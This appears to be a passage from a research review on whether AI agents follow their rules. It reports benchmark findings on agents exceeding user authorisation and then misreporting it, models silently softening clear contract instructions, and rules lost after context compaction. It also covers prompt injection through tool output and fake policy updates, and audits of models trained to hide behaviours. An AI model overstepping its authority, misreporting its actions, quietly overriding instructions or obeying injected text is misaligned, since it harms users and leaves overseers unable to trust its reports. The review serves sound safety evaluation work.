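Only some kinds of extra deliberation helped. Qwen3-14B scored 51.0% when it answered directly and 57.3% when it reasoned first. Making it reason for longer did not raise the score further. Zhang and colleagues' method, ALIGN3, raised the score to 62.9% and used only about 280 more tokens per answer than ordinary reasoning. It introduces the content rules first, the safety rules near the end of the reasoning, and the whole list for a final check. Since longer reasoning alone had no effect, the gain probably comes from showing the model the rules again just before it answers. Having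 the model criticise and rewrite its answer 15 times used about 20 times as many tokens as ALIGN3 and reached only 58.0%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same rewriting lowered the score from 44.5% to 35.2%.

### Conflicts with users and with tool output

A rule in an agent's context usually competes with other instructions. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 such conflicts. In some, a user asks for something the system prompt forbids. In others, a tool returns text containing an instruction that conflicts with what the user wants. Models followed the higher-ranking instruction in 84.6% of the conflicts with users and 69.6% of those with tool output. They succeeded more than 96% of the time on similar tasks without a conflict, so the conflict itself accounts for most of the failures.

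Overall scores ranged from 32.9% for Qwen3-235B to 97.8% for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every instruction in tool output in all five test runs. Grok 4.20 upheld the system prompt against users 92.7% of the time but resisted instructions in tool output only 61.2% of the time. A shop that tested such a model by arguing with it as a customer would not find out how easily a forged note in an order record could steer it.

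The results also depend on what the rule governs:

| What the rule governs | Kept when a user's request conflicts | Kept when tool output conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted topics and opinions | 93.8% | not tested |
| What a tool may be used on, and with which inputs | 91.5% | 76.7% |
| Accurate and complete reporting | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Language, wording and format | 84.5% | 49.8% |
| Disclosure of information | 82.0% | 80.3% |
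| Which tools the agent may use | 71.0% | 77.7% |
| Completing the user's task | not tested | 66.6% |

Models were better at staying on a permitted topic than at reporting faithfully. They stayed on topic 97.1% of the time when a user tried to change the subject, but when the system prompt required certain details from a record, they retained them only 68.7% of the time. When text in a tool's output told the model to misreport what the tool had found, models resisted in 45.4% of cases. This makes agents hard to supervise, because a user can easily spot an off-topic answer but has to open the record to notice a missing detail.

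Compliance with rules about tools varied just as much. Models obeyed a ban on one particular tool 89.5% of the time and a ban on all tools 53.2% of the time. They followed rules that restrict the inputs to a permitted tool, such as the shop's $100 limit, 91.5% of the time.

McCauley and colleagues also varied the wording of the system prompt. Adding a clause that told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule raised average compliance in direct conflicts with users from 78.3% to 93.2%. When they also prescribed the exact refusal to give, the score dropped to 85.0%. But a model that obeyed the rule could now fail by phrasing its refusal differently, so the drop does not mean that models broke the rule more often. For instructions in tool output, a detailed warning in the system prompt raised the average from 63.4% to 76.2%. With that warning, Grok 4.20 went from 31.0% to 88.9%, while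 Qwen3-235B stayed at about 5%.

Text can mislead a model even when nobody intends it to. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DistractionIF, a benchmark of documents that each contain three harmless leftover notes, such as "Output as JSON" or an editor's request to revise a paragraph. The model must translate, polish or otherwise process the document. It passes only if it completes the task, keeps the right format and ignores all three notes.

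Among Qwen3 models that answered without reasoning, the pass rate fell from 66.0% for the smallest (0.6 billion weights) to 37.6% for the largest (235 billion). Su and colleagues suggest that larger models look for structure in the document and mistake the notes for instructions. Reasoning made the small and medium models worse but helped the large ones that use only part of their weights for each token. The evidence for a decline with size comes from a single model family, whose largest member also came last in *IH-Benchmark*, so the decline may reflect how Alibaba trained Qwen3 more than a general property of large models.

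Su and colleagues then used GRPO, the reinforcement learning method GEPA was compared with, to train models to ignore such notes. This improved robustness by up to 15.5% without harming general instruction following. Here training addressed a fault that an investigator could not trace to any clause in the user's instructions. But ranking instructions correctly also has risks, because the coding agents that obeyed Xu and Wu's outdated files were following the higher-ranking text.

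### Limits on what an agent may do

People often leave limits on an agent's actions unstated. Someone who asks an agent to suggest emails to delete has not authorised it to delete any, even though the request does not say so. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents respect such limits. They developed the 286 tasks in their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, from 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it, and a list of actions that the user did not authorise. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, but does not authorise it to post there from the user's account.

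The researchers ran four models at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses, 6,864 runs in total. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one of GLM 5.3. The rate was almost the same, 19.1%, in runs where the agent completed the task, so completing the task did not indicate that an agent had stayed within its authority.

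More reasoning barely helped, with a rate of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. In SpecBench, reasoning usually raised scores. The results may differ because SpecBench's rules are written out, so a model that thinks longer can check its answer against them, while an agent in AuthorizationBench first has to notice that a limit exists.

In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under an innocent pressure (23.5% of runs) than under a malicious instruction (17.6%). The rate also depended on the harness, even with the same tasks and user instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in two of the harnesses and 18.9% in the third.

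Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, effort and subject area. This does not prove that asking prevents overstepping, because whatever makes an agent ask in a given run may also make it careful.

The 19.2% rate of overstepping may be much higher than the rate in everyday work, because the researchers built the tasks from known failures and put a pressure towards overstepping into each one. It therefore does not support their inference that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one. The benchmark also counts only the unauthorised actions on each task's list, so it may have missed others. Its simulated user always answers promptly and consistently, unlike real users. The comparisons between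 conditions are more trustworthy than the 19.2% because the conditions share these features.

Overstepping is worse when the agent also misreports it. *The Agent Knew* (2026) describes agents that take an unauthorised action and then ask permission as though they had not yet acted. When the user refuses, the agents report that they could not complete the action. The misreports persisted even when the researchers put the true activity log in the context. A shop should therefore check refunds against its payment records rather than the agent's summary. The paper also quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems on why the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization".

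Stating a limit explicitly may not be enough either. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* presents a set of tests called LARA, which place agents in a simulated business with access to email, customer records and phone calls. It reports that agents broke the EU's AI Act and data protection law even when instructed to comply, and it concludes that no instruction "binds behavior". This is right in that instructions don't guarantee compliance, but it is too strong if it means that they have no effect, as the tests of long sessions below show.

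### Added steps and restraint

*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) compares rules that require an agent to do something extra with rules that require it to hold back. The rules come from the AI contribution policies of real open-source projects, many of which adopted them because AI-written contributions overwhelm the volunteers who review them. The researchers gave four coding agents 106 reported bugs from 49 projects, with each bug testing one of four kinds of rule. In the first condition, the agents worked unaided. In another, the researchers quoted the relevant clause in AGENTS.md, which the harness loads automatically. In a third, an agent that had broken the rule received one message naming the clause and asking for a correction.

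The table gives the lowest and highest compliance among the four agents.

| Rule | Unaided | Clause quoted | After one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Refuse to contribute, because the project bans AI | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Leave a critical step to a human | 0% | not measured | 0–33% |

Part of the problem was that agents rarely looked for the rules. When the harness had not already loaded the policy, they opened the relevant file in only 12 of 347 unaided runs. An agent that never opens the file acts without seeing rules that an auditor can read.

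Quoting the clause solved that problem, but its effect on compliance was mixed. Three of the four agents disclosed their involvement more often. Quoting made almost no difference to whether the agents ran the checks, although a single correction did. Agents still rarely refused, even after an explicit correction. GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 cases after it was told that the project banned AI contributions.

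These zeros come from small samples. A result of 0 out of 30 is consistent with a true rate of up to 11.6%, and 0 out of 9, the result in the tests of leaving a step to a human, is consistent with a rate of up to 33.6%. More importantly, a user had asked the agent to fix the bug, and the rule required it to drop the task because of a clause that someone else had written. An agent that ranks its user above a project file would continue. Yang and colleagues also counted a finished change with a written description as a submission, although a person could still have decided not to send it, so audits of real commits are better evidence of what reaches the projects.

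Agents are better at some kinds of restraint than others. Models in *IH-Benchmark* did better at keeping to permitted topics than at anything else, and they obeyed a ban on one tool far more often than a ban on all tools. This may depend on whether the agent can obey the rule and still do most of what the user asked. If so, a shop would do better to write "send refunds above $100 to the manager's queue" than "do not issue refunds above $100", because the first wording gives the agent something to do. But none of these tests compares the two wordings, and agents did badly at leaving steps to humans in the few runs that Yang and colleagues have, so the shop should try both.

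### Silent changes to clear instructions

An agent can also depart from its instructions by being too cautious. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) gave 15 models 145 clear, lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms the parties had already negotiated. It counted how often a model weakened or altered the instructions without mentioning it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 62 of the 145 (42.8%) and Claude Fable 5.2 for 43 (29.7%). The other 13 models averaged 5.8%, with a high of 13.8% for Gemini 4 Neon. The rate was highest in legal work, at 70.8% for the two Claude models and 19.9% for the rest.

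Users can see a refusal, but if a model softens one sentence of a contract, they find out only by comparing the draft with the request. Rereading the instructions does not explain the change, because they were clear. The tendency presumably comes from training.

Resisting bad instructions evidently does not guarantee that a model will follow good ones. An earlier Claude model resisted every instruction in tool output, but its successors have the worst record in this test. The rates depend on what counts as weakening an instruction. A lawyer might consider an added caveat good drafting, though the model could still have pointed out that it had added one.

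AlShikh also challenged the Claude models about 65 of these changes, over four turns each. The models admitted to substituting their own judgement in 75.4% of the cases. These admissions are weak evidence of why the models made the changes, because a model under repeated questioning may agree with the accusation.

### Long sessions and lost rules

In the tests described so far, the rule stayed in the context or in a file the agent could open. In a long session, compaction may remove it. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often agents then break the rule. Each session began with one of nine rules, such as a $100 limit on purchases or a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. A long stretch of harmless work followed, and then a request for something the rule forbade. A program checked whether the agent's final tool call broke the rule.

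Chen ran each condition 189 times across seven models:

| Condition | Runs in which the agent took the forbidden action |
|---|---|
| No rule given | 47% |
| Rule given, full history in the context | 0% |
| Rule given, history compacted once | 30% |
| Rule given, history compacted, rule re-inserted | 0% |

The second row is the best result for specification documents in any of these tests. Agents took the forbidden action almost half the time without the rule and never took it with the rule. This is strong evidence that instructions affect behaviour. It also shows that agents can decline a user's request, at least when the rule is explicit and simple and appears in the same conversation.

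One compaction undid almost two thirds of that effect. Violations of the $100 purchase limit rose from 0% to 43%. Results ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5.

Chen has good evidence that losing the rule caused the violations. Across several compaction tests, agents broke the rule in none of the 90 runs where a judge found that the summary had kept it, and in 38% of the 315 runs where it had not. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when a summary omitted it, and in 0% when the rule was restored to that same summary. The length of the history alone was not responsible, because GLM-5.1 also obeyed the rule throughout an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens.

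The model that writes the summary can matter more than the model that acts on it. DeepSeek-V4 broke the rules in 93% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 13% when it worked from GLM-5.1's. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the gap is large. An investigator who examines only the model that issued a refund could easily blame that model for an error caused by the summary.

Compaction mostly affected rules that exist only in the context. Violations of the five company rules rose by 50 percentage points on average, compared with six points for four widely shared safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Chen attributes the difference to training, which already teaches models to refuse such requests. This is an advantage of putting a rule in the weights, but it applies to norms that developers have trained models on heavily. The result does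 not show that a shop could make its refund limit equally durable by fine-tuning on a few hundred examples.

Chen deliberately made the summaries very short. 7% of agents broke the rule when the limit was 300 words, and 28% did when it was 15. But repeated compaction raises the rate, which reached 78% after four rounds. Violations also occurred with a ready-made summariser from LangMem, a agent memory library that developers use, reaching 95% for DeepSeek-V4 and 70% for GLM-5.1 in 20 runs each. A lost instruction may also explain why an agent deleted a Meta researcher's emails in February 2026, as SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts.

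A simple remedy is for the harness to put the exact text of the rule back into the context after each compaction. This took about 47 tokens, and the agents still completed 99% of the permitted actions that Chen tested. Rules did not decay when they were in a system message that the harness always preserves. A shop's refund limit is therefore fairly safe in the system prompt if the harness works this way, but not if a manager typed it into the conversation. Even with the rule re-inserted, an attack message posing as an official policy update led to violations in 17% of runs. Labelling the original rule as impossible to override reduced this to 10%.

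Agents can also become less likely to follow rules that are still in the context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) found that this happens to prohibitions as a conversation grows, while agents continue to follow instructions to do something. According to Chen, Gamage attributes this to the model having to spread its attention over more and more text. A harness that restores rules only after compaction would not address this, though one that repeated them at regular intervals might.

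### How small failure rates add up

A long session also gives an agent more chances to break a rule. If the agent follows a rule with probability p at each step where it applies, and the steps are independent, the chance that it never breaks the rule in n such steps is pⁿ. At 99% adherence, the chance of completing 100 such steps without a violation is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Adherence per step | No violation in 10 steps | In 100 steps | In 1,000 steps |
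|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

For a 95% chance of a clean session of 100 steps, the agent would need to follow the rule at 99.95% of them.

Real steps are unlikely to be independent. Suppose each session has 100 steps, and in 1% of sessions the harness drops the rule at the start and the agent breaks it at every step. If the agent never breaks the rule in the other sessions, adherence per step is 99%, and 99% of sessions have no violations. If every session instead contains exactly one violation, adherence per step is still 99%, but every session has a violation. A shop therefore needs to measure adherence over whole sessions as well as single steps.

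Coding agents' failures accumulate across rules and cluster in certain tasks. *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 217 programming tasks whose rules came from system prompts, project files, tool descriptions and users' requests. Each task had an average of 33 yes-or-no checks. The models passed between 80% and 86% of the checks, but they passed every check in only 10% to 28% of the tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, passed 85.6% of the checks, and passed every check in 28.1% of the tasks. If its failures had been independent, it would have passed every check in less than 1% of the tasks, so they must have been concentrated in some of the tasks.

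High adherence is also hard to verify when another model does the judging. In Ding and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.5's share of perfect tasks was 25.9%, 27.2% or 31.3%, depending on which of three models judged it. In 97 of 100 AuthorizationBench runs, the judge agreed with a human on whether the agent had overstepped. That is accurate enough to show that agents overstep often, but not to tell 99% adherence from 99.9%. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 1% of clean runs, a perfect agent will appear to have 99% adherence. Even the judge in *IH-Benchmark*, which matched human labels on all 300 answers in a sample, could still have an error rate of up to about 1%.

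The shop can check the refund limit without a model judge by having a program read the tool calls, as Chen did, since the log records both the amount and the approval. It would need about 6,000 independent test cases without a violation to be 95% confident that the agent breaks the rule less than 0.05% of the time. A program cannot check a rule such as "use judgement with angry customers" in this way, and a model judge that agrees with human reviewers may still interpret the rule, as they do, in a way the shop never intended. Simulated customers also try only the arguments that someone thought to give them, so 6,000 simulated requests without a violation would not establish how the agent responds to an excuse that nobody anticipated.

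## Experiments on tracing an action to its cause

Adherence tests count how often agents break a rule, but they do not show why an agent broke it on a particular occasion. The argument from readability depends on people being able to find that reason in the document. A counterfactual test checks this directly by replaying the case with the suspect clause removed or reworded.

### Replaying the $140 refund

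Suppose the shop adds this sentence to its prompt after the $100 rule: "Customers may already have a manager's approval." The writer wanted the agent to check the manager's queue before asking the manager again. The owner of the faulty coffee grinder claims that a manager approved the refund by phone, and the agent pays. The shop then reruns the conversation from the customer's message onwards, with a dummy refund tool so that no money moves. In this invented example, the agent pays in 18 of 20 reruns with the sentence in the prompt and in 2 of 20 without it. The sentence raises the refund rate by 80 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 52 to 90.

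Deleting the sentence does not show why it mattered. The agent may have taken it to mean that a customer's word is enough, or any mention of approval may have had the same effect. In a third batch of reruns, the shop could replace the sentence with "An approval counts only if it is in the manager's queue." If refunds stay near 2 in 20, the ambiguity was the cause, and the shop has also found a fix.

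One rerun of each version would be far less informative. If the prompt has 40 sentences and only this one matters, an investigator might delete each in turn and rerun the case once. With any of the other 39 deleted, there is still a 10% chance that the agent doesn't pay, so about four of them will wrongly appear to be causes. There is also a 10% chance that the investigator will miss the real cause because the agent pays even without that sentence. Twenty reruns per sentence, 800 in all, would mostly solve this, but a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would still flag about two of the 39 by chance, so the investigator should confirm any flagged sentence on fresh reruns. Smaller effects need many more reruns. A fall from 12 in 20 to 8 in 20 is compatible with anything from a 46-percentage-point reduction to a 10-percentage-point increase.

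Experiments still need to be repeated when the model's random sampling is turned off. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) explains that a hosted model's outputs can vary even then, because rounding errors depend on how many requests the provider's computers process together.

### The step at which the agent committed itself

Shah built an open-source tool that applies the same logic to the steps of an agent's run:

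1. Save the exact state before each decision, including the system prompt, tool descriptions and message history.
2. Change one thing at a chosen step. The tool can draw the agent's action again, force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit the context or swap in another model.
3. Let the agent continue from there many times and score each outcome.
4. Compare the share of bad outcomes with the original run, and report a confidence interval.

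Redrawing an action also redraws every later decision, so a harmless action can seem to affect the outcome. Suppose the agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. If the investigator redraws the lookup, the agent also decides again whether to refund, and some runs will end without a refund. Shah's rule is to blame the latest step at which redrawing still reliably changes the outcome. Here that is the decision to refund, since the tool call and confirmation follow from it almost automatically.

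This rule fails when two steps cause a failure only together. For such cases the tool estimates Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. Let v(S) be the chance of failure when the original actions at the steps in S stay fixed and the agent redraws the rest. For two steps, the first one's share is

φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})].

In Shah's test, a simulated process failed only if both of two steps went wrong. The published total effect of 0.91 implies that v is 0.09 with neither step held fixed, 0.3 with one and 1 with both. Each step's share is the average of the two increases, ½(0.21 + 0.70) = 0.455, and the tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45. Measuring each step while the other was held fixed would give 0.7 for each, or 1.4 in total, which counts part of the effect twice.

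These tests show that the arithmetic works on simulated processes with planted causes, but not how well it works on a real agent, where nobody knows the true cause in advance. The demonstrations also used mock tools, and an agent whose tools send real emails or move real money is much harder to replay.

### Scoring sentences by the model's probabilities

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, avoid reruns by measuring the probability the model assigns to the action it took. Their method, *agentic attribution*, first gives the model the history one piece at a time (a user message, a tool result, a retrieved memory) and records how much each piece raises the log-probability of the action. It then examines the sentences within the pieces that raised it most.

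A sentence scores well if removing it makes the action less likely and if it makes the action likely on its own. When the two measures are added, the term they share cancels, which leaves

score(s) = log p(a | s) − log p(a | C without s),

where a is the action, s the sentence and C the context up to and including the piece under examination. The method therefore favours sentences that are enough to prompt the action when the rest of the context is not.

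In one illustration, a customer asks about a late delivery and the agent issues a refund nobody requested. The method traces this to a stored memory that earlier refunds had earned high ratings. A search for errors might have missed the refund, because the customer was probably happy with it.

Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight runs they constructed with Llama-3.1-70B. Its top-ranked sentence matched the human annotators' choice 93.75% of the time, compared with 81.25% for simply leaving out one sentence at a time. These percentages correspond to 15 and 13 correct answers out of 16, so the gap could easily be chance. The annotators marked the sentences that seemed most likely to have caused the action, so agreement with them shows that the method finds plausible causes. It doesn't show that the method finds causes nobody would guess, which are the ones an investigator most needs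 help with.

The first stage may also work poorly on system prompts. The shop's ambiguous sentence enters the context before the customer has asked for anything, when a $140 refund on a particular order is very improbable. The customer's message would then greatly raise the probability, so the first stage would attribute the refund mostly to that message. Applying the second stage to the system prompt whatever the first stage finds would avoid this, but would still require the model's probabilities for a given action, which many commercial providers do not supply.

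### From a complaint to a proposed edit

Zhao, Misra and Pandey (2026), in *TRACE*, describe a system built at Amazon that goes on to edit the source it blames, which makes it the closest of these methods to the promise that people can find the faulty clause and change it. It works in three stages:

1. A detector looks for signs of dissatisfaction, such as a user correcting the agent.
2. A second model states the gap between what the user expected and what the agent did. It then reads the log backwards to find the earliest step that introduced the gap.
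3. A third model treats that finding as a hypothesis, opens the documents involved and proposes to create, update or delete text. A person reviews the proposal.

In the main worked example, a finance assistant clears a $45,000 consulting invoice. Its procedure document still sets the threshold for extra review at $50,000, although the company lowered it to $25,000 some months earlier. Every tool call succeeds, and the agent ignores two database records that indicate a need for review, because the procedure does not mention those fields. After an auditor objects, TRACE identifies the procedure document as the cause and proposes updating it with the new threshold.

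On 60 synthetic failures, TRACE identified the right step 72.7% of the time and proposed the right kind of edit to the right file 82% of the time. The second figure is higher because the third stage often recovered from a wrong diagnosis. On ten of the more complex failures, the system found the right step in only four. Access to the files helped most when the fault lay in the knowledge base. In those cases, the system chose correctly between adding missing text and updating old text 83% of the time with access and 33% of the time without it.

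Zhao and colleagues call the 82% "fix effectiveness", but they count a proposal as effective if it matches the label on the synthetic case, without rerunning the agent with the edited text. All 60 failures also began with a fault in what the agent was given or could retrieve, so the test contains no case in which the model failed to follow a clear document. A system could score well and still wrongly blame the text whenever the weights are at fault. The shop could guard against this by replaying each failure with the proposed edit before accepting it.

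### The failing step and the clause behind it

Much more research aims to identify the step where a failed run went wrong. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) sorts the methods into four groups: comparing patterns in successful and failed runs, asking a language model to read the log, fine-tuning a model for the job, and intervening in the run to see whether the failure disappears.

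Asking a model to read the log is the cheapest method, but it remains unreliable. On Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, early model judges identified the step that caused the failure about 14% of the time. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reported results for GPT-5.6 and recent Claude models. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a method that maps which steps used the output of earlier steps, then traces errors along that map, and tested it with three other models.

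| Benchmark | Average steps | Method | Right step named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short runs | 9 | GPT-5.6 and Claude models, asked directly | 43–52% |
| Who&When, long runs | 29 | GPT-5.6 and Claude models, asked directly | 25–39% |
| Who&When, all runs | – | Three other models, shown the whole log | 15–18% |
| Who&When, all runs | – | The same three models with DeFA | 49–53% |
| Who&When Pro, text runs | about 7.5 | Three other models, shown the whole log | 68–72% |
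| Who&When Pro, text runs | about 7.5 | The same three models with DeFA | 76–80% |

On long runs, the models gave between 7 and 11 correct answers out of 28, so the results are weak evidence about which model is best.

Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small open models. On the short runs, a Qwen model named the failing step 12.7% of the time when asked, while a classifier trained on its activity found the step 47.6% of the time. They conclude that models' internal activity contains information about the failure that is missing from their answers. But the classifiers learned from labelled examples, so some of the gap may reflect regularities in the benchmark.

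Real logs are often much longer. For *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) collected logs of 50 failures, with a median length of 286,000 tokens. They found that models tend to settle on an early, plausible cause and leave much of the log unread. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.471 out of 1 at first, 0.479 when told only to reconsider, and 0.608 when told to challenge its answer and look for evidence it had not examined. GPT-5.5 rose from 0.356 to 0.569 with either instruction. On short logs, the follow-up instructions did not help, since the model had already read nearly everything, and they often pushed it towards a wrong answer.

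Locating the step where an agent failed does not explain why it failed. DeFA located the failing step in up to 80.3% of the Who&When Pro runs but classified the type of error correctly in at most 41.0%. Even a correct error type, such as a wrong input to a tool, does not identify the clause that led to the error. In the shop's case, a perfect method would locate the moment when the agent decided to pay, but all 40 sentences of the prompt were in the context at that moment. The investigator would still have to do the reruns to find the clause, but would know where to start them.

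An agent may also fail when no clause is faulty. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, has one category for agents whose default habits override a stated instruction and another for agents that ignore a clear instruction for no reason the analyst can identify. An investigator who assumes that faulty text causes every failure will misclassify both kinds.

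A diagnosis can still be useful when it is inexact. Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's reports into a program that revises an agent's written skills, and accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when the same program ran without the reports. This is a more practical test than matching an annotator's label, because it measures whether the edits helped.

### The agent's own explanation

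The shop could ask the agent why it paid, or read the reasoning it wrote before paying, but a model can act on a text without mentioning it in either. TRACE relies heavily on the written reasoning, because phrases like "According to the KB" (the knowledge base) show which document to open.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, measured how often this happens in 15 open-weight models. The models answered questions on which people disagree, such as whether a county should resettle refugees, after seeing evidence of the user's own leanings. This evidence either stated the leaning outright or left the model to infer it from emails or browsing history. The same wording appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The researchers kept only cases in which the model took no firm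 side without the evidence. Of the answers that matched the user's leaning, they counted those whose reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. They were right not to count passing mentions, because a model can notice a text without acting on it, as the coding agents did when they reported a conflict and still followed the outdated file.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the evidence came from a tool than from the user, and less often when they had to infer the leaning. The gap between user and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. A system prompt telling models to name their sources narrowed this gap for only seven models, and for Qwen 3.5 it did so mostly by making the models less open about what users had told them. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. A second judge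 gave higher rates of disclosure throughout but confirmed both patterns.

This is a problem for the shop, because a forged approval in an order record would arrive as tool output. The absence of the record from the reasoning is weak evidence that it had no influence. The experiment concerned users' opinions rather than instructions, so the size of the effect may differ.

Agents also misstate where an idea came from. In *XYEval* (2026), users gave agents misleading advice, and the agents often presented it as their own hypothesis. First-person claims ("I think…") more than doubled when the prompt contained misleading advice. Someone reading only the reasoning would blame the model for a mistake the user had suggested.

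Explanations after the fact can also mislead because the model may be justifying an action it didn't choose. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that explaining an answer the model chose differs from justifying one that the experimenter imposed. An investigator can easily blur the two by pasting the log into a fresh session and asking why "you" issued the refund. If the provider has since replaced the model, the new one might not have issued the refund, yet it will probably give a fluent reason for it.

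More elaborate questions can make a model's explanations less faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit an input so that their own answer would change. Telling them to pick out the important evidence first made the edits smaller and more like a human's, but less faithful to what drove the models' answers. Keeping the original conversation in the context gave the most faithful results in 12 of 20 settings.

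Developers can train models to explain their own behaviour better. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes training a model to name the causes of its behaviour and the counterfactual experiments that demonstrate them. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that such explanations can reflect changes in a model's behaviour even when the explanations used in training describe the old behaviour. There is limited evidence that these results carry over to new settings. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), current tests of whether reasoning is faithful remain tied to particular tasks and constructions.

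An agent's explanation is therefore best used as a list of possible causes to test. If the agent says that it relied on the sentence about existing approvals, the shop can test that sentence first, which may avoid several hundred reruns. It still needs some reruns to establish whether the sentence caused the action.

### Tracing behaviour to training examples

Influence estimates try to predict how a trained model would behave without certain training examples, so that nobody has to train it again to find out. If training has minimised the average loss over N examples, removing example z changes the log-probability of action a in context x by approximately

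(1/N) ∇log p(a | x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

Here ℓ(z) is the loss on the example, ∇ denotes how a quantity changes with each weight, and H describes the curvature of the average loss. H has a row and a column for every weight, so researchers can only approximate it for a large model. Another approach adds up how far each example's updates during training pushed the weights towards the action.

It is unclear how far to trust these estimates on large models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), a study of training-data attribution, cites an earlier paper whose title is a question about whether influence functions work on large language models at all. A more basic problem is that an agent rarely learns a habit from a single example. If 300 of the shop's old conversations show an agent taking a customer's word, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so the estimated influence of each will correctly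 be tiny. The shop would learn more by retraining without the whole group.

Investigators without the training data can look for its traces in the model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025) ran 10,000 samples of unrelated web text through a model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in internal activity over the first five tokens. They translated that difference into words, and added it to the fine-tuned model's activity to exaggerate its effect. With the difference added, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave investment tips when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

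An investigating agent based on GPT-5 received these results. Across 33 fine-tuned models, it identified the broad aim of the training 91% of the time, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat with the models. It got most of the details right 30% of the time, compared with 1% for the chat-only agent.

The traces fade under more realistic conditions. Mixing in a tenth as much unrelated text as training text weakened them substantially, and with equal amounts of each, the investigating agents could no longer reliably identify even the topic. Broad chat training left few traces or none. If the shop includes examples of ordinary work in the training, this helps to preserve the agent's other behaviour but probably makes the training harder to detect. Even a clear trace would show only that someone had trained the model on refunds, and would not explain the $140.

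### Auditing a model for hidden behaviour

Auditors who don't know what a model has learned first have to find the behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 hidden behaviours and four training methods. The behaviours include flattering users, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers then trained the models not to confess. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour, any of which could count as correct.

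The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations when it could only chat with the target model, and in 58.0% when it also had the best tool. That tool used a helper model to write many fragments of plain text, which the target model then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read the target model's internal activity helped on some models, but none matched the best text-based tools overall.

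Success depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of investigations of the easiest group, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% of the hardest, which had learned it from example conversations. The hardest group had also been trained more strongly against confessing. When the training against confession was the same, the agent found about 40% of the behaviours taught through documents and 34% of those taught through examples using chat alone. This is modest evidence that training on a written description leaves a model easier to audit.

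The benchmark may be too hard because most developers do not train their models to deny what they learned. It may also be too easy because every model has something to find, whereas an auditor of a real model has to avoid false alarms. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested this in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, using eight harmful fine-tuned models and five harmless ones. Their auditor could question the model before and after fine-tuning and inspect the training data.

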